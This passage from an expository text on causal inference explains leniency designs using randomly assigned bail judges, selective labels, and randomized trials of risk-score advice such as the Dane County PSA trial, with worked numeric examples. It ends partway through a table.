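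Peysakhovich and Eckles reduce the bias by discarding tests whose measured effects could easily be chance. To decide how strict to be, they split every test group in half, estimate the effects from one half and check how well these predict outcomes in the other. They tried this in simulations based on 798 test groups from Facebook and seven measures of user behaviour. Ordinary two-stage least squares had over 70% less squared error than plain regression, and discarding weak tests reduced the error substantially further. However, they set the true effects themselves and assumed that the tests affected the outcome only through the seven measures, so the simulations cannot show whether exclusion holds in practice.

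If version B was also more accurate and nobody measured accuracy, pooling can still give the wrong answer. Two later papers, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) and *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), show that analysts can sometimes correct for an unmeasured path like this by using other recorded behaviour as a stand-in. The stand-in for accuracy might be how often users correct the chatbot. The correction requires stand-ins that capture the unmeasured path well enough, and the earlier paper's method also assumes something close to the measured causes having the same effect on everyone.

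*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that many organisations have too few long experiments to learn from experiments alone how short-term changes affect long-term outcomes. Participants generally agreed that these relationships hold only among tests of the same kind. Results from old tests of notifications, for example, can become outdated as the notifications change.

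### Missing and extreme probabilities

Most companies do not record the probability with which their systems showed an item, because computing it for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation. ZOZOTOWN's researchers recovered theirs by simulating the algorithm with its stored settings. Athey and colleagues propose something similar for systems that an analyst can rerun. For a system that draws between two stored candidates, they recommend repeating the draw until the kind of answer that the user saw has come up a fixed number of times, say five. The number of draws divided by five then equals, on average, the correct weight, which is one divided by the probability. With a probability of 0.2, this takes about 25 draws. If the analyst instead repeated the draw 20 times and divided by the estimated probability, the weights would be too large on average, by roughly 20% if the true probability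 is 0.2.

The analyst must rerun the same system that served the user. This is often possible with language models, since providers keep most older versions available, but recommendation systems may change too frequently. There is a simple test: among users for whom the reruns show the friendly answer 80% of the time, about 80% should really have seen it. The test would also expose a log that contains only the runner-up from a fixed ranking. Such a runner-up had no chance of being shown, so there is no random draw to exploit. (An analyst might still use near-ties in the ranking scores, as with the hospitals near a cut-off.)

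Small probabilities make the estimate unstable. In the first pair of the example, each user who saw the plain answer counts four times as much as one who saw the friendly answer. With a probability of 0.01, a single user would have a weight of 100. Whole answers from a language model are an extreme case. If the tokens in one 300-token answer are on average 5% more probable than those in another, the whole answer is over two million times as probable. Two independent answers from the same model avoid this problem because they need only equal weights. For other systems, Athey and colleagues drop users whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but this excludes the people to whom the system tailors its choices most strongly.

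### Users who affect one another

Users can affect one another's outcomes, just as hospitals that share patients can. On a holiday rental site, listings with smiling hosts may take some of their bookings from other hosts, so showing smiling hosts to everyone would raise total bookings by less than the estimated effect.

Algorithms in a test can also affect each other through their training data. If two recommendation algorithms both learn from the clicks of all users, the new one can benefit from data that the old one generated. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) compares ways to reduce this problem. One is to train each algorithm only on the clicks of its own users, although it then has less data than it would after a full launch. Another is to assign whole clusters of similar users to the same algorithm.

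Companies that introduce a new version in stages can check whether users affect one another's behaviour. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a test based on users whose own version stays the same from one stage to the next. The test detects such effects if changes in these users' behaviour are more strongly related to which other users got the new version than they would be if those assignments were randomly reshuffled.

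## Bail decisions by judges assigned at random

In many American courts, whichever judge is on duty decides on bail, and some judges release far more defendants than others. Researchers can use this variation to learn how defendants behave after release, which they need to know to evaluate a proposed bail algorithm. The algorithm would probably release some people whom judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. This is the same selective-labels problem as in the loan examples.

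In economics, a leniency design is a study that uses the assignment of decision-makers as an instrument. Leniency here means how often a judge releases defendants, compared with other judges who could have received the same cases.

### A strict judge and a lenient one

Suppose a court assigns cases at random to two judges, with these results for every 100 cases:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
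|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 60 | 80 |
| Released defendants with a new arrest before trial | 12 | 18 |
| New arrests as a share of those released | 20% | 22.5% |
| Defendants detained, outcome unknown | 40 | 20 |

The arrest rates of 20% and 22.5% seem to suggest that the lenient judge's extra releases add little risk. But the 22.5% is an average that includes all the low-risk defendants whom both judges would release. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release, the 20 extra releases account for the 6 extra arrests:

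$$\frac{0.18-0.12}{0.80-0.60}=0.30$$

So 30% of the marginal defendants, those whom only the lenient judge frees, would be arrested again. A court that wants its strict judge to decide like its lenient one needs this number.

It is harder to find what the arrest rate would be if the court released everyone. The lenient judge's 100 cases include 18 known arrests and 20 detained defendants, so the rate is between 18% and 38%. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) uses such a range for each judge. If r is the share of the judge's cases that end in release, and a is the share that end in release and a new arrest, the arrest rate for all defendants lies between a and a + (1 − r). The strict judge's range, 12% to 52%, contains the lenient judge's range and so does not narrow it.

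These ranges also limit the possible effects of releasing everyone. If each judge hears half of the cases, the court now releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of them are arrested again. Releasing the other 30 would bring the total to between 18 and 38 arrests, so between 10% and 77% of the newly released would have a new arrest. That range includes the 21% rate among those now released, so two judges are not enough to tell whether the people now in jail are riskier. With more judges, the range can be narrower. Kolesár and colleagues applied the method to New York City and found that the additional defendants released would probably have higher misconduct rates than those judges already release.

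### New York's rota

The New York figures come from *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), which covers 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. The judges released 73% of the defendants. The outcome is pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

A supervising judge in each of the city's five county courthouses rotates judges through day and night shifts, and a coordinator spreads cases evenly over open courtrooms. Judges can ask for particular days or shifts, and defendants on weekend nights may differ from those on weekday mornings. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare only cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year. Within these groups, they find little relationship between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded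 characteristics, though the joint test is close to significant for Black defendants (p = 0.10).

The exclusion restriction is more debatable. A bail judge makes only one decision in a case, and so has few other ways to affect misconduct. But that decision can take several forms, including release on a promise to return, cash bail and supervised release. Suppose the lenient judge often orders supervision, and this prevents one arrest per 100 cases. Without supervision there would have been 19 arrests instead of 18, and the estimate for marginal defendants would be 35% instead of 30%. Arnold and colleagues cite two studies in which the amount of cash bail had no separate effect on defendants, but that doesn't rule out an effect of supervision.

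### Letting an algorithm take over from the lenient judge

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used New York's bail records to ask whether an algorithm could make better decisions than judges. They and Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) dealt with the missing outcomes by a method called contraction, which works like this in the two-judge example:

1. Take the 80 defendants whom the lenient judge released. All of their outcomes are on record.
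2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk and detain the riskiest 20.
3. Count the arrests among the remaining 60, and compare them with the strict judge's 12 arrests among 60.

If the 20 riskiest defendants account for 9 of the 18 arrests, jailing them would leave 9. The algorithm would then have prevented three more arrests than the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

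This comparison doesn't need monotonicity, because random assignment makes the two judges' caseloads alike. However, it evaluates the lenient judge and the algorithm working together. The lenient judge had already detained 20 people, perhaps because of something said at the hearing that wasn't in the algorithm's data.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and colleagues showed that simple machine-learning models could predict missed court dates better than judges while reducing both jailing and racial disparities. Chen and colleagues summarise the early work more cautiously, calling contraction a heuristic that showed algorithms outperforming some judges.

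The more defendants an algorithm would release whom the lenient judge detained, the harder it is to tell whether it would do better on its own. Suppose it releases 80 defendants. The lenient judge also released 70 of them, and 10 of those were arrested. The judge detained the other 10, so we don't know how many of them would have been arrested, and the algorithm's total could be between 10 and 20 arrests, compared with the judge's 18. If the algorithm instead releases only 2 people the judge detained, and 14 of the other 78 were arrested, its total is between 14 and 16, so it does better than the judge whatever those 2 people would have done.

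### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If one judge released every defendant, the arrest rate in that judge's cases would be the rate for all defendants. No judge in New York does this, but some come fairly close. Arnold and colleagues plot each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, fit a line or curve, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. In the two-judge example, the arrest rate rises by 2.5 points as the release rate rises from 60% to 80%. Extending that line to a release rate of 100% gives an arrest rate of 25%.

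This approach allows judges to rank defendants differently. In a model that Arnold and colleagues use to show this, each judge j ranks defendants from 0 (the first to release) to 1, and releases everyone up to rank κ_j. Expected risk rises in a straight line with rank, and its slope λ_j measures how well the judge tells risky defendants from safe ones. Since released defendants have an average rank of κ_j/2, compared with 1/2 for all defendants, the judge's misconduct rate among the released is

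$$m_j=\mu-\lambda_j\,\frac{1-\kappa_j}{2}$$

where μ is the rate for everyone. With μ = 25% and λ = 0.25 for both judges, the formula gives exactly 20% and 22.5%.

Differences in skill do not bias the extrapolation if they are unrelated to leniency, because they average out over many judges. If lenient judges are less skilled, the extrapolation overestimates the arrest rate at full release. For example, if the lenient judge had a λ of only 0.10, that judge's arrest rate would be 24%. A line through 20% and 24% would reach 28% at full release, although the true rate is 25%.

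Arnold and colleagues needed the average risk to measure racial discrimination. White defendants in New York had a release rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants in the same courtrooms and shifts. Some of this gap could reflect real differences in misconduct, which the records show only for people who were free. An estimate of average risk solves this problem. If 25 of every 100 defendants would be arrested again when released, the lenient judge, whose releases lead to 18 arrests, frees 18/25, or 72%, of those defendants and 62/75, or 83%, of the others. Doing this calculation separately by race gives release rates for white and Black defendants who would behave the same way. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained after this adjustment.

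Arnold, Dobbie and Hull show in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that assessing an algorithm in this way requires both the average risk and, for each race, the covariance between the algorithm's recommendation and how defendants would behave if released. Researchers need the covariance because some of the people an algorithm would release were in jail, so their outcomes are missing, whereas the defendants a judge released all have outcomes on record.

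### A formula for everyone's risk

Chen and colleagues give a formula that requires no extrapolation. For defendants with recorded features X,

$$P(Y^*=1\mid X)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(DY,Z\mid X)}{\operatorname{Cov}(D,Z\mid X)}$$

where D = 1 means release, Y = 1 means a new arrest, Y* is what a defendant would do if released, and Z is the number of the judge. With two judges this is the ratio from before, 0.06/0.20 = 30%, but now it is supposed to hold for everyone and not only for marginal defendants.

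To see when this is justified, let U stand for everything about the defendant that the judge noticed and the records omit. Chen and colleagues show that the numerator equals

$$E\big[\,P(Y^*=1\mid X,U)\cdot\operatorname{Cov}(D,Z\mid X,U)\ \big|\ X\,\big]$$

The formula is therefore a weighted average of risk, in which defendants count more if their release depends more on which judge they get. Chen and colleagues prove that it equals the plain average, and is therefore correct, exactly when this dependence is uncorrelated with risk.

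Chen and colleagues give three situations in which the condition would hold. The records might contain everything that predicts a new arrest. The hidden traits that influence judges might be independent of those that influence arrests. Or judges might all respond to hidden traits in the same additive way, so that moving from the strict judge to the lenient one raises every defendant's chance of release by the same 20 points. The third is impossible if the strict judge already releases some defendants with a probability above 80%. The first two are implausible for bail hearings, because judges look for signs of risk and see more than the records show. Chen and colleagues therefore call the condition too strong.

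The following answers are all compatible with the two judges' records and differ only in what they imply about the 20 defendants whom both judges would detain.

| Assumption | Arrest rate of those 20 | Arrest rate of all defendants |
|---|---|---|
| They are like the marginal defendants | 30% | 24% |
| The straight line continues | 35% | 25% |
| The covariance formula holds | 60% | 30% |
| None | 0% to 100% | 18% to 38% |

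A third judge can reveal that the condition fails. Suppose a third judge releases 70 defendants, with 16 arrests among them, and each judge hears a third of the cases. If the judges are numbered 1 to 3, the covariances depend only on judges 1 and 3. The answer is still 30% if those are the strict and lenient judges, but it is 4/10 = 40% if they are the strict and new judges, and 2/10 = 20% if they are the new and lenient judges. How the judges are numbered should not affect the defendants' risk, so at least some of these answers must be wrong.

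Without the condition, Chen and colleagues use a range instead. An analyst can narrow it with a milder assumption about how risky any type of defendant could be. If every type has a risk between 5% and 60%, the 20 defendants in jail would, if released, add between 1 and 12 arrests to the lenient judge's 18. The range for all defendants would then shrink from 18%–38% to 19%–30%.

The researchers tested both approaches on simulated decision-makers rather than on court records. Besides the home-loan experiment, they simulated 10,000 people with three possible outcomes and five decision-makers who also responded to hidden traits. Reweighting the data by recorded features was hardly better than ignoring the problem. Classifiers trained on the ranges performed close to those trained on complete data. In one comparison where the condition held, classifiers trained on the ranges were right 60.7%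 of the time, and those trained with the exact formula were right 60.1% of the time. When the researchers dropped the condition and added large errors to the estimated inputs, the figures were 53.3% and 43.9%. But the exact formula was slightly more accurate when the condition held and the errors were moderate.

### Judges who rank defendants differently

The estimate of 30% for marginal defendants depends on monotonicity, which means that both judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for release. But judges might weigh a missed court date or a violent charge differently, and they might also differ in skill. A less skilled judge makes more mistakes, and so will detain some people whom a stricter but more skilled judge would release. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which differences in skill explained about 40% of the variation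 in diagnosis rates.

Manchanda and colleagues looked for such differences in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They used 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, in which 21 magistrates decided whether to grant a personal bond (release without paying cash up front). For most magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. But magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a rule that always refuses would also match most decisions. The researchers had also excluded the cases that no good formula could predict, which made up 2% to 33% of each magistrate's total.

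Different magistrates also seem to follow different formulas. Similar cases received the same decision 76% of the time when one magistrate heard both, but about 55% of the time when different magistrates heard them. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. The study matched similar cases instead of relying on random assignment, so some of this disagreement may reflect differences between defendants that aren't in the records. But if one magistrate is stricter with young defendants and another is stricter with those who have old warrants, neither will release everyone the other would, so monotonicity fails.

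A weaker condition, which Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023) call average monotonicity, may be enough when there are many judges. As Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe it, for each defendant, the judges who would grant release must be more lenient on average than those who would detain. Suppose three judges with equal caseloads release 60%, 70% and 90% of defendants. A defendant whom only the 70% judge would detain violates ordinary monotonicity, because the stricter 60% judge would release them. Average monotonicity still holds for this defendant, because the two judges who would release them have an average release rate of 75%, which is above 70%. It fails for a defendant whom only the 60% judge would release. Such a defendant gets a negative weight in the estimate, like the defiers in the first section.

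Impossible estimates can reveal serious violations of average monotonicity. If a third judge released 65% of defendants, with 18 arrests per 100 cases, comparing that judge with the strict one would give 6 extra arrests among 5 extra releases, a rate of 120%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues formalize this check as a test of average monotonicity, which also checks whether the estimated share of marginal defendants with any given characteristic lies between 0 and 1. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the assumption holds, because misranked defendants must be numerous and unusual to push an estimate out of bounds. Failing it could also mean that assignment was not random or that exclusion was violated.

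Courts in which several judges rule on the same case provide more direct evidence. Sigstad (2026) found that monotonicity often fails on such panels but, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, also that the disagreements were too mild to bias leniency estimates much. This supports using the ratio for marginal defendants, with some caution because judges on a panel hear the same arguments and may influence one another, while a New York bail judge decides alone after a hearing of a few minutes.

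### Many judges with few cases each

Researchers have to estimate a judge's true leniency from the judge's decisions. Suppose 100 judges apply the same standard and hear 10 cases each. By luck, some get nine low-risk defendants, release all nine and look lenient. Their defendants also have fewer arrests, but only because they were low-risk to begin with. Two-stage least squares treats this apparent leniency as real, which causes the same bias as pooling many small A/B tests.

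The bias arises because each defendant's own release counts towards the judge's measured leniency. Analysts can avoid this by measuring leniency from the judge's other cases. But when judges are comparable only within the same court and period, subtracting the court's average release rate, which still includes the defendant, introduces a bias that usually runs in the opposite direction. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the UJIVE estimator, which adjusts for court and period first and leaves the defendant out when it estimates how judges differ.

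They show how much this matters using 32,514 first patent applications by startups. A plain regression estimates that a patent raises the chance of a later application by 23.4 percentage points. Two-stage least squares with an indicator for each examiner gives 23.2, with a standard error of 1.6, while UJIVE gives 17.3, with a standard error of 5.5. Two-stage least squares therefore nearly reproduced the plain regression's result and made it look much more precise than it was. But in New York, the average judge heard more than 2,200 cases, so one defendant has very little effect on a judge's measured leniency.

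### Reassigning cases or changing judges

Courts can become more lenient in several ways, and the same data may predict the effects of some but not others. If the court in the example gives all its cases to the lenient judge, it can expect 18 arrests per 100 cases. This prediction requires random assignment and assumes that a heavier caseload doesn't change how the judge decides.

If a quota made the strict judge release 80%, that judge might choose the same 20 additional defendants as the lenient judge, with 6 arrests among them. But the strict judge might instead choose the 20 whom neither judge has released, and the arrest rate among them could be anything from 0% to 100%. Monotonicity doesn't rule this out, because it is a condition on the judges' current decisions. Kolesár and colleagues prove that when detained defendants cannot commit the misconduct in question, monotonicity never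 narrows the range of possible results for policies that only add releases. They call the debate over monotonicity a distraction in such cases.

A limit on how much judges disagree narrows the range. Suppose the strict judge, under the quota, would detain at most 5% of the people the lenient judge releases, or 4 of the 80. The strict judge's 80 releases would then include at least 76 of the same people. Swapping up to 4 people can change the lenient judge's 18 arrests by at most 4, so the strict judge would have between 14 and 22. Of these, 12 are among people the strict judge already releases, which leaves between 2 and 10 arrests among the 20 new releases, a rate of 10% to 50%.

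Kolesár and colleagues applied this reasoning to a quota for New York that would make the other 90% of judges match the most lenient 10%. Assuming only random assignment and exclusion, they could not bound the misconduct rate of the newly released defendants at all. They obtained an informative range by also assuming a limit on how much judges disagree, which they estimated from Sigstad's panels. They also studied Massachusetts prosecutors, who decide whether to pursue minor charges. Giving all cases to the most lenient prosecutors would probably reduce later offending. The data support the same conclusion about a quota only if prosecutors agree with each other more than is plausible, or if the effects of dropping charges do not vary much among the people they disagree about.

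### Defendants whom no judge releases

New York judges almost always deny bail in cases of murder, kidnapping, arson and major drug offences, which make up about 0.8% of the sample. Other defendants may be just as certain to be detained, for reasons that only the judge can see. More data from the same judges would not help estimate how any of these defendants would behave if released. Extrapolation produces an estimate by assuming that the pattern among released defendants also holds for them, which the records cannot confirm.

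Some conclusions about an algorithm hold whatever these defendants would have done. Liu and colleagues study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of algorithms that cannot be made more accurate for one group without becoming less accurate for the other or less fair. In one version, accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means similar selection rates for both groups. They show how to check whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier for at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If there is no such set, they construct another algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

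A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose judges have released 80 of every 100 defendants with certain recorded features, and 10 of those 80 were arrested again. Detaining all 100 would be wrong for at least 70 of them, while releasing all 100 would be wrong for at most 30. If such defendants are equally common among white and Black defendants, an algorithm that releases them all instead of detaining them all is more accurate for both groups and leaves the gap in release rates unchanged. This comparison counts a needless detention and a new arrest as equally bad, which many courts would dispute.

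Liu and colleagues' exact results depend on the assumption that recorded features account for any link between release and misconduct, which is doubtful for bail. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues read hearing records for a sample of the decisions that no good formula could predict. All the sampled decisions involved errors in the data, charges outside the county, or details that the magistrate mentioned and the database lacked. If such details also help predict new arrests, released and detained defendants with identical records differ in their risk of a new arrest.

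Researchers can observe how defendants whom every judge would detain behave after release only if some of them are released. Kolesár and colleagues point to Kentucky, where Albright (2022) studied a policy that automatically released defendants with certain recorded characteristics. Such a policy lets researchers observe outcomes for people whom every judge would have detained, but only if those people meet its criteria, and officials are unlikely to extend it to the defendants they consider most dangerous.

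## Risk scores shown to judges and admissions officers

Courts that use risk algorithms usually leave the decision to a judge, who can ignore the algorithm's score or recommendation. The value of this advice depends on how much it changes judges' decisions and how those decisions affect defendants. If a court shows judges the advice in a random half of its cases, researchers can study both.

### Advice as an instrument

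Suppose an algorithm recommends cash bail for a group of defendants, who would have to deposit money with the court to go free before trial. A coin flip determines whether the judge sees the recommendation.

| | Judge sees the advice | Judge doesn't see it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 50% | 40% | +10 points |
| New arrest | 19% | 20% | −1 point |

The first difference is the effect of the advice on decisions, and the second is its effect on arrests. The coin flip is enough to identify both. Dividing the second by the first gives −1/10, so cash bail lowers the risk of a new arrest by 10 percentage points among defendants who get it only because of the advice. This estimate also requires that the advice affects arrests only through cash bail (the exclusion restriction) and never makes the judge drop cash bail (monotonicity).

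If a trial finds no change in arrests, the reason may be that the judge ignored the advice or that cash bail makes little difference to how defendants behave.

Algorithms recommend cash bail for some defendants and release for others. When the judge follows both kinds of advice, the changes in the judge's decisions can cancel out on average, and monotonicity fails if the analyst pools all defendants. Researchers can avoid this by running the algorithm on every case, including those where the judge doesn't see the result, and comparing defendants with the same recommendation.

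### The trial in Dane County

The first known field trial of this kind in criminal justice took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes its design and early results. The trial's algorithmic advice came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date and of new criminal activity from 1 to 6, and it also flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns these scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court.

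A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff provided a printout of the PSA if the number was even. The early data cover 1,891 people who had their first hearing during the trial's first year. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, break down the judge's decisions by what the PSA recommended, and their counts give these rates of cash bail:

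| PSA recommendation | Cases | PSA not shown | PSA shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 1,212 | 14.9% | 11.4% | −3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 679 | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 points |
| All | 1,891 | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 points |

The PSA had little effect on decisions on average, as Imai and colleagues concluded, but this average combines two changes in opposite directions. Agreement between the judge and the PSA rose by 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). Weak evidence also suggests that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, although the sample included only 400 women.

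The share of defendants with new criminal activity was 27.3% when the judge saw the PSA and 28.0% otherwise. Applying the ratio estimator to all cases would imply that each additional cash bail keeps 1.7 people from offending, which is impossible. The instrument is too weak when the analyst pools both kinds of advice. Even among defendants for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, the first-stage F statistic is only about 5.

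Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results for cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found modest but statistically significant shifts in decisions towards the advice. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. The rate of new criminal activity for all defendants was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, and there were no significant effects on missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

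They suggest two explanations. One is that the PSA was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in this county, since people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. The other is that cash bail rarely deters anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a signature bond but not under cash bail. If so, perfect advice could prevent misconduct by at most about 5 in every 100 defendants.

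Their conclusion that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes is too strong. Suppose cash bail reduced the rate of new offences by 20 percentage points among the defendants whose decision changed. The PSA changed the decision for about 13 in every 100 defendants with a score of 5, so the rate in that group would fall by only 2.6 points. The effect across all defendants would be smaller, and the trial could easily have failed to detect it.

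### Whether the decisions improved

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or impose cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it. Errors of the second kind are invisible because of selective labels. But random assignment makes the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond the same in both groups, so each additional one the judge releases means one fewer needless cash bail. The change in the error rate is therefore

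$$(a_1-a_0)-(b_1-b_0)$$

where a is the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and then misbehave, b is the share who get one and behave well, and the subscript is 1 if the judge saw the PSA. For new criminal activity, the early counts imply that errors fell by a little under 2 points, with a standard error of almost 4. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement.

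They also put bounds on the error rate the court would have had if it had always followed the PSA. For missed court dates and violent offences, following the PSA would have led to more errors than the judge made. One reason is that the PSA was harsher, recommending cash bail for 36% of defendants, whereas the judge imposed it on 25% when not shown the PSA. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to worse decisions. These comparisons give both kinds of error equal weight, and a county that considered new crimes much worse than needless bail might prefer the harsher rule.

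Imai and colleagues ask whether the PSA makes the judge stricter with "preventable cases", defendants who would offend only if released. If cash bail never causes an offence, the PSA can reduce offending only by changing decisions about these defendants. Its effect on their rate of cash bail is then the fall in offending divided by their share of all defendants. A fall of 0.7 percentage points and a share of 5% give an effect of 14 points, with a standard error of about 40. The early data are therefore far too imprecise to tell whether the PSA helped the judge identify the people whom bail would deter.

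### Other ways for advice to affect defendants

The PSA printout could violate the exclusion restriction, even though defendants have little reason to care whether the judge saw a score. Besides the score, the printout recommended a level of supervision, and the prosecution and defence lawyers saw it too. If a high score leads to more supervision as well as more cash bail, the estimate for bail includes the effect of supervision. The same problem can arise when some judges order supervision more often than others.

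A later trial in Utah removes some of these problems. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 first arrests in four counties where judges decide from paper files, without a hearing. No lawyer argues about the score, and the defendant has no way of knowing whether the judge saw it. The Utah judges were stricter than the PSA, and seeing it made them more lenient. The published percentages imply these rates for defendants whom the PSA recommended releasing without cash bail:

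| | PSA not shown | PSA shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge requires no cash bail | 20.2% | 28.1% | +7.9 points |
| New criminal activity within two years | 13.2% | 14.0% | +0.8 points |

The ratio suggests that dropping cash bail raises the risk of new criminal activity by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. The estimate is still imprecise, but the instrument is much stronger than in Dane County. When judges didn't see the PSA, 9.8% of the people they released without cash bail offended again, compared with 14.0% of those with cash bail. This naive comparison has the opposite sign, probably because judges released the safer people without cash bail.

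The exclusion restriction could still fail in Utah if a favourable score leads judges to set lower bail for defendants who still have to pay. Imai and colleagues have every file that the judges saw, so they assume that defendants with similar files are comparable whatever the judge decided, instead of using the PSA as an instrument. They use this assumption to argue for scores that predict behaviour both with and without cash bail, since an ordinary risk score can't identify the people whom bail would deter.

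### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* studies 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2022. For each application, a random draw determined which of two models' scores the admissions officers saw, on a scale from 1 to 10. Both models predicted the chance of admission from the application, but one was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were similarly accurate, so the experiment did not require deliberately unfair scores, which a university could hardly give its admissions officers.

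The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants. The researchers grouped these applicants by which model rated them higher, compared admission rates within each group between applicants whose higher score was shown and those whose lower score was shown, then averaged the two differences. Showing admissions officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33).

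The researchers conclude that the score officers saw hardly affected their decisions. However, only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, and the 95% confidence interval includes increases of up to about 1.1 percentage points, more than a quarter of that rate. The steep rise in admission rates with the displayed score doesn't show that officers used it, because strong applications lead to both high scores and offers of admission.

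The study also reports no consistent effect when the models disagreed strongly, but its table appears to contain a mistake. For applicants whom the first model rated higher, the effect at each size of disagreement has the opposite sign from what the admission rates beside it imply. With the signs corrected, the average effect for disagreements of three to six points is about 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.5. This is only suggestive, and the effects at individual sizes of disagreement still differ in sign, but it weakens the claim that even large score differences had no influence.

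The random choice of score changed so few decisions that it would be a very weak instrument for estimating how admission affects students, with a first-stage F statistic of only about 1.6. The experiment also can't be used to test whether showing officers any score at all affected admissions, because they saw one for every applicant.

### Cut-offs between risk labels

Many tools attach labels to their scores, so researchers can study the effect of advice without a randomized trial. Suppose a tool labels defendants "medium risk" if they score up to 49 and "high risk" from 50. If judges impose cash bail on 40% of defendants who score 49 and 52% of those who score 50, the label probably causes most of the 12-percentage-point jump. This is the same regression discontinuity method as in the hospital study.

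*Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) applies this idea to schools. The instrument is whether a pupil's test score reaches a cut-off, and the treatment is the teacher's recommendation of a high or low track. The study assumes that reaching the cut-off affects the track in which a pupil graduates only through this recommendation. This assumption would fail if, for example, parents saw the test result and hired a tutor. The study also assumes that reaching the cut-off never lowers a pupil's recommendation (monotonicity).

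This method works badly with the PSA because its main scores have only six values. Defendants who score 4 have different criminal records from those who score 5, and the judge can see those records even without the score. The Dane County trial avoids the problem by comparing defendants who have the same score. Its cases without a printout could also be used to check a cut-off study, because a judge who can't see the label should treat people on both sides of the cut-off the same way.

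How judges respond to a label can also depend on the defendant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research by Albright on Kentucky, where risk scores determined a recommended bail decision. Judges overrode the recommendation to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The average jump at the cut-off would not show this difference.

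### Judges who do the opposite

A judge who resents an algorithm may shift away from the action it recommends. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) rules this out by assuming a version of monotonicity. In its model, an algorithm can recommend that a manager hire an applicant, recommend against it, or give no recommendation, and advice can only move the manager towards the recommended action. The manager's behaviour then depends only on what they would decide without advice and whether they would change that decision if the algorithm disagreed.

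A trial reveals only the net change in decisions, so defiance can remain hidden. *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) proposes using two instruments that encourage the same treatment but are framed differently. In this example, an algorithm recommends cash bail in either blunt or polite language. Cash bail prevents 0.1 arrests for each defendant for whom the judge follows the advice, and 0.3 for each defendant for whom the judge defies it. The figures are changes per 100 defendants compared with no advice:

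| Wording | Judge adds cash bail | Judge drops cash bail | Net change in cash bail | Change in arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 | 6 | +6 | +0.6 |
| Polite | 20 | 2 | +18 | −1.4 |
| Polite minus blunt | +8 | −4 | +12 | −2.0 |

With the blunt wording alone, the ratio estimator gives +0.6/6, so cash bail seems to raise the risk of arrest by 10 points, although it lowers the risk for everyone affected. The bottom row gives −2.0/12, a reduction of 17 points, which is the correct average for the 8 new cases of compliance and the 4 cases where defiance stopped. This estimate requires that the polite wording never turn compliance into defiance and that the two groups of defendants be alike before the judges see the advice. Assigning the wording at random can make the groups alike.

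### Responses to a different algorithm

People who follow one algorithm may not follow another, so a court can't assume that judges would respond to a new tool as they did to the PSA. Even the more accurate of two algorithms may be less useful as advice. Suppose a manager assesses 100 job applicants, of whom 80 are easy to judge and 20 are hard, and follows the algorithm only for the hard ones:

| | Correct on easy cases | Correct on hard cases | Total |
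|---|---|---|---|
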